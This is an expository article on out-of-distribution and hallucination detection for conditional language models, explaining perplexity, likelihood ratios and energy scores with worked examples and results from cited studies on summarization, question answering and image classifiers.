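# Out-of-distribution detection with energy scores and perplexity for conditional language generation

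## What conditional language models do and what a detector is asked to find

A conditional language model generates text in response to an input text. It might summarize an article, translate a sentence or answer a question, and it tends to work best on inputs that resemble its training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs that come from a different source than the training data, so that a system can withhold its output or pass the case to a person. Two scores for this purpose take little extra computation because they use numbers the model already computes. Perplexity rises as the model gives lower probability to its own output, and the energy score summarizes the size of the raw values behind those probabilities. Researchers later applied both scores to hallucinations, which are generated statements that are false or that the input does not support.

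In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) describe a failure at Google that such a score might catch. They trained an existing summarization model, PEGASUS, further ("fine-tuned" it) on BBC news articles, then gave it articles from a collection that mixes CNN and the Daily Mail. For an article about a man in Kansas City who fled from the police, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted." It generated the same sentence for an article about a skull-shaped potato crisp. Both summaries received a median human rating of 1 out of 5. The sentence is grammatical, so a grammar check alone would not flag it.

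### How a model generates text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. At each step the model computes one raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $V$ is the vocabulary, then

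$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2 they flatten to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect and concentrates probability on the leading token.

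A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and beam search carries several partial outputs forward and keeps the most probable. The program appends the chosen token to the output and repeats the whole calculation, until the model generates a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given the input $x$, is the product of the probabilities at the separate steps:

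$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens generated before step $t$. If a two-token output has probability 0.6 at its first step and 0.5 at its second, the whole output has probability 0.3.

The token probabilities at every step sum to one whatever the input is, so some token always ranks highest. Unless developers have trained the model to decline, it summarizes a chat transcript as readily as a news report. Classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of labels, have the same weakness. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace it to the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data, and note that models can attach misleading confidence to unfamiliar kinds of input. Ren and colleagues expect the problem to be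 worse for text generation, because each token depends on the ones before it, so an early error carries forward, and because a model that can produce any string of tokens has far more ways to go wrong than a classifier with ten labels.

Their experiments used encoder-decoder models, which have two modules. The encoder converts the input into internal vectors, relating each input token to the tokens on both sides of it. The decoder generates the output from left to right and at each step uses all of the encoder's output (*Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, 2025). A decoder-only model has a single module that processes the input and output as one sequence, in which each token draws only on the tokens before it. Decoder-only models have largely replaced the older design for general-purpose use, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues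 (2025) attribute this mostly to the success of the GPT models. They trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, and after training on instructions, the encoder-decoder models did about as well as the decoder-only ones or better. Encoder-decoder models are still being developed, including the family presented in *T5Gemma 2* (2025).

The choice of architecture matters little for scores computed from output logits, because a decoder-only model yields the same product of conditional probabilities, with the input as a prefix. Methods that use the encoder's internal vectors need more adaptation. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work with decoder-only models but did not test this.

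### Unfamiliar inputs, poor outputs and hallucinations

An operator may want a score to detect unfamiliar inputs, poor outputs or hallucinations. Researchers often don't distinguish between these targets, which causes much of the disagreement over perplexity and energy scores.

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the input and the training data, not on how the model processes it, and it is a matter of degree. Ren and colleagues call a shift near when the test data resemble the training data, as with news from another publisher, and far when they do not, as with chat transcripts or stories from Reddit. To support this division, they counted the distinct words that each test collection shares with the BBC training articles, as a percentage of all distinct words in the two combined. The figure was 32.4% for unused BBC articles, 31.1% for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, 17.2% for the Reddit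 stories and 10.4% for one set of chat dialogues. By this measure, the CNN and Daily Mail articles are almost as similar to the training data as unused BBC articles are, yet the model still produced the copyright notices when given them.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is partly a matter of choice. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this with an image classifier and progressively brighter pictures. Its accuracy is 94% on the originals and falls to 80%, 55% and 38% as the pictures get brighter, with no obvious point at which they leave the training distribution. The boundary is even harder to draw for general-purpose language models. The BBC summarizer has a named collection of articles as its reference, but a model trained on a large part of the public web has nothing as clearly defined.

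Calling an output poor is a judgement about the generated text. Ren and colleagues asked three raters to mark each summary from 1 to 5 based on how informative it was, whether it was faithful to the article and how well it read. They also used automatic measures that compare the output with a human-written reference. On a scale where 1 is the best mark, summaries of BBC articles averaged 0.70 and those of CNN and Daily Mail articles 0.62, so most of the unfamiliar news articles did not lead to very poor summaries.

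Hallucination has two senses, which standard definitions tend to join with an "or". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), for example, defines it as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". A factuality hallucination conflicts with the world, as when a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the input, whether or not it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses the faithfulness sense and distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material the document does not contain. One of its examples is a summary about "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and his bid to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. The article is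 about Zac Goldsmith, and there is no MP called Zac Goldwin. The summary also adds the year, which is correct but does not appear in the article.

Unsupported content is common. Maynez and colleagues found it in 73% to 79% of the summaries from each of four models. They also found it in 77% of the summaries that BBC journalists wrote, because these are opening sentences and often state facts that the rest of the article leaves out. It is less clear how much unsupported content is false. Maynez and colleagues judged over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in summaries of BBC articles by a later model, BART. They found that 441 were unsupported but true and 421 were unsupported and not factual,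 a label they also gave to entities they could neither confirm nor refute. The two results are not directly comparable, since one study judged whole summaries and the other judged single entities. A detector that is good at finding unsupported content may still be bad at finding false content, and vice versa.

Detectors with different targets can disagree about the same summary, as an example from Cao and colleagues shows. A BBC article reports what "Mr Juncker" told the European Parliament about asylum seekers, and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article comes from the same collection as the training data, and the summary is arguably better for telling the reader who is speaking, but neither the title nor the first name appears in the article. A detector of unsupported content should therefore flag the summary, while a detector of unfamiliar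 inputs, poor outputs or falsehoods should not. Ren and colleagues gave their BBC summarizer a football report from the CNN and Daily Mail collection. A system that withheld output on every unfamiliar input would have discarded the resulting summary, even though it was a sentence that appears word for word in the article and received a median rating of 4 out of 5.

Guérin and colleagues object to OOD detection more generally. They argue that the operator of a safety-critical system needs a monitor that rejects the model's errors, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for that. It rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, which makes the system less available, and accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, which makes it less safe. They compared six monitors across 54 combinations of unfamiliar data and image classifier, and concluded that strong OOD results can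 give a false impression of safety and do not identify the monitor that catches the most errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly objects that researchers justify their methods as ways to catch failures, but then test them on recognizing outliers.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that a classifier's uncertainty cannot establish whether an input is unfamiliar. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the picture contains features that distinguish the two, and it may be uncertain about an ambiguous picture of a cat. All of this evidence comes from image classification. The reasoning broadly extends to language models, because each generation step is a classification over the vocabulary. But a summary has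 no single correct label, and how much uncertainty and unfamiliarity diverge in generated text has to be measured on generated text itself.

### From a score to a detector

A detector combines a score with a threshold and flags every case that scores above the threshold. Suppose a higher score means a case is more suspect, two bad cases score 3 and 5, and two good cases score 1 and 4. A threshold of 4.5 catches one bad case and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 2 catches both bad cases but also flags the good case that scored 4. Depending on what the detector is meant to find, a bad case may be an unfamiliar input, a poor output or a hallucination.

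To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of bad cases flagged) against the false positive rate (the share of good cases flagged) as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. The two bad and two good cases above form four pairs of one bad case and one good case. The bad case at 5 scores higher than both good cases, while the bad case at 3 scores higher than the good case at 1 but lower than the one at 4. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

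An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranks good cases as more suspect than bad ones more often than not. Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.424 when they used perplexity to tell unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles, because the model's summaries of the unfamiliar articles generally had lower perplexity. Reversing the sign of the score would raise that figure to 0.576, but it would lower the AUROC on Reddit stories from 0.909 to 0.091. An operator who does not know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive therefore cannot fix the score by reversing it.

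AUROC also does not account for how rare bad outputs are. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are bad, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the good ones produces 99 false alarms and nine correct flags.

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, often written FPR@95, is the share of good cases that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the bad ones. Lower is better. In the small example, the detector has to catch both bad cases, so it also flags the good case at 4, and the rate is 0.5. Many papers on image classifiers instead count familiar inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

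Under either convention, the result depends on which cases the evaluator labels as good. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports this measure for a range of OOD scores on small photographs. Every score was much better at separating unfamiliar pictures from correctly classified familiar ones than from misclassified familiar ones. A test of OOD detection counts an alarm on a misclassified familiar picture as a mistake, even though that alarm would help a user who wants to avoid errors.

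Quality often comes in grades, and splitting outputs into good and bad loses information. Kendall's rank correlation instead checks whether the score and the quality rating put each pair of outputs in the same order. It subtracts the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divides by the number of pairs. A useful score should be higher for the worse output in each pair. If the four cases above, which scored 1, 3, 4 and 5, have quality marks of 5, 2, 4 and 1 respectively, this holds for five of the six pairs, all except the outputs that scored 3 and 4. The correlation between score and quality is therefore (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. Ren and colleagues flip the sign, so that a larger positive number means a better predictor of quality. On that scale 0.2 is a modest result because, without ties, it corresponds to 60 pairs in the right order for every 40 in the wrong one.

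## Perplexity and other likelihood scores

Likelihood scores measure how much probability a model gives to a text. The most direct is the sequence log-probability, the logarithm of $p(y \mid x)$. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, it equals

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Each term is zero or negative, so long outputs tend to get low totals even when the model gives high probability to every token. Dividing the total by the number of tokens, $T$, gives the length-normalized log-probability. Perplexity reverses the sign of that average and exponentiates it:

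$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means every token had probability 1. A model that chose among $k$ equally probable tokens at every step would have a perplexity of $k$. Perplexity also depends on the temperature. With the three-token vocabulary from the previous section, an output consisting of the leading token has a perplexity of 1.50 at temperature 1 and 1.97 at temperature 2, so a threshold chosen at one temperature does not carry over to another.

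### What averaging hides

Suppose a three-token output has token probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.162, whose logarithm is −1.82. The average per token is −0.61 and the perplexity is 1.83. The table compares this output with two longer ones.

| Output | Sequence log-probability | Perplexity | Mean token probability | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens: 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | −1.82 | 1.83 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
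| 30 tokens: one at 0.2, the rest at 0.9 | −4.66 | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| 30 tokens, all at 0.9 | −3.16 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Sequence log-probability can rank a long output with no doubtful tokens as more suspect than a short output with one. Perplexity corrects this by averaging over tokens, but one doubtful token in a 30-token output may then raise the score only from 1.11 to 1.17, the same value as if every token had a probability of about 0.86. If the doubtful token is a date or a surname, the average hides the part of the answer that most needs checking.

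Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that this dilution can become almost total. They consider a model that has to copy a string of bits. In a wide class of decoder-only models, changing one bit of a long enough input barely changes the output probabilities. A model that copies one long string with near certainty will therefore produce the same output when one input bit is changed, and get that bit wrong. The correct answer then has one improbable token among many probable ones, and its perplexity approaches 1 as the string grows. The researchers also tested Google's Gemma 3 4B on a string of zeros and on the same string with a one at the end. As the strings grew, the probability of the correct final bit fell sharply while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together, although the measurements were noisy.

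The reported perplexity is computed on the correct answer. Detection is harder because a detector can only score the model's own answer. The model assigns high probability to the wrong part of that answer, so there is no low-probability token for averaging to obscure.

### Relatives of perplexity

Mean token probability is the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. It is less sensitive than perplexity to very improbable tokens. If the middle token of the three-token output had probability 0.001 instead of 0.2, the mean would fall from 0.67 to 0.60, while perplexity would rise from 1.83 to 10.7.

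Scoring an output by the probability of its least likely token avoids dilution, since that probability is 0.2 in both outputs that contain the doubtful token. But the score again depends on length. If each token independently had a 5% chance of a probability below 0.2, a three-token output would contain such a token 14% of the time and a 30-token output 79% of the time. A token may also have a low probability only because several wordings would have done equally well.

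Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one step, over the whole vocabulary:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v) \log p(v)$$

Two steps at which the chosen token has probability 0.5 can have very different entropies. If one other token has the remaining probability, the entropy is 0.69, but if 50 other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 2.65. Entropy also doesn't depend on which token the program picks. If the program samples a token with probability 0.05 and the only other token has probability 0.95, perplexity rises sharply, but the entropy at that step is just 0.20. Like perplexity, mean entropy averages over the steps, which dilutes the effect of a single uncertain one. Maximum entropy uses only the most uncertain step and tends to rise with output length.

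A model is often less confident where it makes mistakes, so these scores can be evidence of whether a text is right, but none of them involves checking the text against the facts. A model that gives probability 0.99 to each token it writes has a perplexity of 1.01 whether its answer is right or wrong. Even the perplexity of correct answers can be misleading on unfamiliar data. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to decide whether strings of up to 16 bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation became positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. That copy was also among the most confident, and each confident mistake raises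 perplexity sharply because of the logarithm in its formula.

### The likelihood of an input and the likelihood of an output

Researchers use "perplexity" to mean either a score of the input text, based on $p(x)$, or a score of the output given the input, based on $p(y \mid x)$. A decoder-only model can compute both because it can assign a probability to every token of its prompt. An encoder-decoder model such as PEGASUS assigns no probability to its input, so computing $p(x)$ requires a second model.

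The two can move independently. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)}$$

If an input has probability $10^{-60}$ and the input and output together have probability $9 \times 10^{-61}$, the output has a conditional probability of 0.9, because dividing the second probability by the first cancels the rarity of the input. A page of random characters that ends with the words "The capital of France is" is extremely improbable as text, but a model may still give "Paris" a probability close to 1. An ordinary news article, by contrast, allows many good summaries, and each of them may have a low probability.

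Whether an example is out of distribution depends on the input, so $p(x)$ seems the natural quantity to measure. Output perplexity is more convenient because generation already produces the token probabilities needed to compute it. Ren and colleagues treated output perplexity as the counterpart of a classifier's confidence and found it poorly suited to detecting out-of-distribution inputs in both summarization and translation.

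### Why unfamiliar data can get high likelihood

Using $p(x)$ for detection assumes that a model of the training data should give low probability to other kinds of data, a premise Christopher Bishop put forward in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested it on image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found clear exceptions. They trained Glow, which can compute the exact likelihood of an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

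They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one color value of one pixel and a lower figure means a more probable image. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, and the unfamiliar house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits, with 1.833 bits per dimension for the digits and 2.958 for the clothing. Two other types of image model showed the same reversal, and averaging five copies of Glow did not remove it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

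Their explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. For a single dimension, their approximation of the gap in average log-likelihood is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\log p)''(x_0)\,\left(\sigma_q^2 - \sigma_{p^*}^2\right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the shared mean, $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of the unfamiliar data and $\sigma_{p^*}^2$ is that of the training data. Near a peak, the second derivative of $\log p$ is negative, so unfamiliar data with a smaller variance get a higher likelihood. For a standard bell curve, the second derivative is −1. If the training data have variance 1 and the unfamiliar data 0.25, the log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data is 0.375 higher per dimension, and these differences add up over thousands of dimensions. The approximation also fits the observations that turning images grayer, which shrinks their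 variance, raised their likelihood, and that images of a uniform color scored best, at 0.589 bits. However, the derivation covers only a simplified version of Glow.

For text, the premise holds better on average. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares the perplexity that OLMo, a language model with public training data, gives to short factual statements with the number of times their word sequences occur in those data. The two correlate strongly, which suggests that perplexity can indicate how well the training data represent a statement. But the premise fails when texts also differ in length. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses newsgroup posts as the familiar data and short sentences from movie reviews as the unfamiliar data. The raw likelihood from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2,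 a language model from Meta, gave an AUROC of 0.008. In almost every pair of a post and a review sentence, the review sentence had the higher likelihood because the review sentences are much shorter.

### Dividing by a second likelihood

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), several of whom later worked on the summarization study, offered another explanation and a correction in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They divide an input into background, which many kinds of data share, and semantic content, which is specific to the training data. In text, common function words would be background. They found that the background can dominate the likelihood. In a model trained on pictures of clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so the model can give them high likelihoods.

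Their correction trains a second model on corrupted copies of the training data. At each position, with a probability that usually worked best between 0.1 and 0.2, a program replaces the original value with a random one. This destroys the specific patterns but leaves the general statistics. The score is then

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the main model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. A low value marks an input as suspect. Suppose the background part of a familiar text has a log-probability of −40 under both models, while its specific content has −10 under the main model and −25 under the background model. The totals are −50 and −65, so the score is 15. An unfamiliar text with simpler background might have −20 for the background and −25 for its content under both models. Its total of −45 beats the familiar text on raw likelihood,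 but its score is 0, which correctly marks it as the more suspect of the two.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The gain was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755, on a more realistic test of recognizing DNA fragments from bacterial classes discovered after a cutoff date. The researchers used other out-of-distribution data to choose the background model's settings, and an operator may not have such data.

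Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, object to describing the likelihood ratio as a fix. They see no paradox in the result of Nalisnick and colleagues, and think the mistake was to expect a single density to solve the problem, because deciding which of two sources an input came from requires a description of both. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports them by showing that, for any given false alarm rate, thresholding the ratio of the two true densities catches the largest share of inputs from the other source. In practice nobody has the true density of all unfamiliar data, so the quality of the detector depends on what replaces it. Using raw likelihood amounts to assuming that unfamiliar data are uniformly random, which for text would mean random strings of characters.

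Operators of fine-tuned language models already have a better substitute in the model before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues divided the likelihood under the original model by the likelihood under the fine-tuned one, so a high ratio suggests that the text is out-of-distribution. This raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000 on the newsgroup posts and review sentences. They also tested requests to a digital assistant, holding out some categories so that the unfamiliar requests differed in meaning but not style. The AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.993 on one such dataset and from 0.821 to 0.917 on another.

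The ratio did worse than raw likelihood on spam text messages, with an AUROC of 0.866 against 0.960. The researchers point to deliberate misspellings, which make spam a poor match for the ordinary language that the original model represents. Fine-tuning the second model on spam raised the ratio's AUROC to 1.000, but that requires examples of what the detector is supposed to find.

The difference between inputs and outputs also matters in question answering. Zhang and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models, one fine-tuned on mathematics and the other on law, on the same three sets of unfamiliar questions. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, the mathematics model calculated a percentage of states and concluded "The answer is: 30". The researchers computed one ratio for the question, one for the answer given the question, and one for the answer alone.

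| Unfamiliar questions | Model | Question | Answer given question | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | Mathematics | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Mathematics | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Law | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| BoolQ | Law | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| PIQA | Law | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

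The ratio for the answer given the question was the best of the three for the mathematics model, but for the law model it was the worst on two of the three collections. On PIQA, its detection was nearly perfect for the mathematics model and almost completely reversed for the law model. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 0.5 throughout, but at 0.61 it is a weak detector.

More recent evidence for the value of a second likelihood comes from the related task of detecting AI-written text. Detectors often treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing, so they wrongly flag people who write formally. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) measures this error as the AUROC with which a detector ranks formal human text as more machine-like than informal human text. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.51, about chance, when the detector compared each text's log-likelihood with the value expected under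 the model for such text.

### Background shift and semantic shift

The best score also depends on how the unfamiliar data differ from the training data. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish two cases for text classifiers. A background shift changes features that don't affect the correct label, as when a movie review classifier receives reviews of local businesses. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, as when articles cover topics absent from training.

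They compared two detectors of similar size. GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned on the familiar texts, supplied the perplexity of each input. RoBERTa, a classifier, supplied its confidence, the probability of its most probable label. The table gives the AUROC for some of their comparisons.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Main shift | Input perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
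| News on five topics | News on other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries, four classes | Entries from ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Sentences from movie reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Full movie reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | MNLI sentence pairs | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
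| MNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Perplexity did better than confidence in 11 of the 12 main comparisons with a background shift, and confidence did better in both comparisons with a semantic shift. Two comparisons are weak evidence for the semantic-shift result, and on the encyclopedia entries perplexity did better when measured by the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. But a controlled experiment showed the same pattern. Adding longer stretches of unrelated text to movie reviews helped perplexity more, while moving more news topics out of the training data helped confidence more.

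The two scores differ because a classifier's $p(y \mid x)$ depends on the features that separate the labels, so changes to the rest of the text have little effect on it. Perplexity depends on every token, so it can miss a small change in meaning. Confidence has a low AUROC of 0.575 on business reviews, but this is not necessarily a fault. The classifier labeled 94.4% of those reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the familiar sentences, so its confidence was justified.

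Perplexity and confidence were both poor detectors on data that other researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the test data repeated the phrase "and true is true" five times after the first sentence, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, because language models give repeated text high probability. Its AUROC fell to 0.045 on pairs that differed by an antonym and so shared most of their words. Confidence stayed near chance on both, at 0.516 and 0.553. Arora, Huang and He note that an attacker could use repetition to get past a detector based on a language model.

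They compute perplexity on the input. The output perplexity of a summarizer or translator is closer to the confidence score they use, since both come from $p(y \mid x)$. This makes output perplexity's weak result on news from another publisher less surprising, because the topics and the task stay much the same and the shift is mostly in background.

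## The energy score and what it adds to probability

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If three tokens have logits 10, 8 and 7, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. Perplexity, token entropy and the other likelihood scores are therefore the same for both sets of logits. The energy score differs because it also depends on how high the logits are overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* for detecting unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers, and researchers later applied it to generated text.

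### From logits to energy

The name comes from physics, where a system at a given temperature is more likely to be in a low-energy state than in a high-energy one. Energy-based models in machine learning assign a number to each combination of an input and a label, and a lower number means that the two fit together better. The Gibbs distribution turns such energies into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-E(x,k)/\tau}}$$

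Here $K$ is the number of labels and $\tau$ is the temperature. The formula has the same form as the softmax, so Liu and colleagues define the energy of an input and a label as the negative of that label's logit, $E(x,y) = -z_y(x)$. Any trained classifier provides these energies without retraining.

Physics also has a single energy for the whole set of states, the Helmholtz free energy. It comes from the denominator of the Gibbs distribution, which physicists call the partition function:

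$$E(x) = -\tau \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)/\tau}$$

At temperature 1, the energy score is the negative log-partition value, which is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. A higher score marks an input as more suspect, although many papers reverse the sign so that familiar inputs score higher. For the logits 10, 8 and 7, the exponentials sum to about 26,104, and the energy is −10.17. For 5, 3 and 2, they sum to about 175.9, and the energy is −5.17. The second case is more suspect by this measure, even though the softmax probabilities are identical.

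Taking the logarithm of the highest probability shows how energy relates to a classifier's confidence:

$$\log p_{\max}(x) = z_{\max}(x) + E(x)$$

In the first case, 10 − 10.17 is −0.17, which is the logarithm of 0.84. Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs tend to have both a higher top logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity above, the top logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so each energy was close to the negative of the top logit.

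Energy and perplexity can also move in opposite directions. The table adds a case where the model assigns equal probability to the three tokens.

| Logits | Highest probability | Perplexity of the leading token | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 7 | 0.84 | 1.19 | −10.17 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.84 | 1.19 | −5.17 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.33 | 3.00 | −6.10 |

The last row has the highest perplexity, but its energy is lower than that of the confident second row. When the top logit stays the same, spreading probability over more options increases the sum of exponentials, which lowers the energy and makes the case look less suspect. The log-partition value can exceed the top logit by at most the logarithm of the number of options, which is 2.3 for ten labels and 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. This effect can therefore be much larger in text generation than in the classifiers for which Liu and colleagues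 designed the score.

They also tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones made familiar and unfamiliar pictures harder to separate. As the temperature rises, the score approaches the negative of the average logit, apart from a constant, and the largest logits lose their extra weight. They recommend a temperature of 1, which leaves no setting to tune.

### How much it helps on images

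Liu and colleagues compared the energy score with the highest softmax probability on the same trained networks. As is usual for image classifiers, they defined the false positive rate as the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts at the 95% threshold. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) made the same comparison on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The table combines results from both papers.

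| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | False positive rate, softmax | False positive rate, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six collections | 51.04% | 33.01% | 0.909 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | Indoor and outdoor scenes, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six collections | 80.41% | 73.60% | 0.755 | 0.796 |
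| ImageNet | Average of three far shifts | 51.45% | 38.39% | 0.853 | 0.899 |
| ImageNet | NINCO, a near shift | 56.87% | 60.58% | 0.800 | 0.797 |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the energy score lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 by 18 percentage points, but it raised the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, by only 0.01. On textures it lowered the false positive rate at the same threshold but also lowered the AUROC. The AUROC on house numbers fell slightly too, from 0.919 to 0.910. The energy score may therefore help a great deal when an operator needs to accept 95% of familiar inputs, but it may help little or not at all when the operator can reject more of them.

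The ImageNet results suggest that the gain also depends on the kind of shift. Energy did better than softmax confidence on the three far shifts but slightly worse on the near one. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) also found near shifts harder. With a different network trained on CIFAR-10, energy averaged an AUROC of 0.876 on two near shifts and 0.912 on four far ones.

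Liu and colleagues went on to use energy in training. They gave the classifier extra pictures from a large web collection as examples of unfamiliar data, and added two penalties to its loss. One applies when a familiar picture has an energy above a chosen limit, and the other when an extra picture has an energy below a second limit:

$$\max(0,\, E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}}))^2$$

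On CIFAR-10, this cut the average false positive rate to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for a softmax-based method that used the same extra pictures. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 47.55% and 58.10%, respectively. Accuracy on familiar pictures barely changed.

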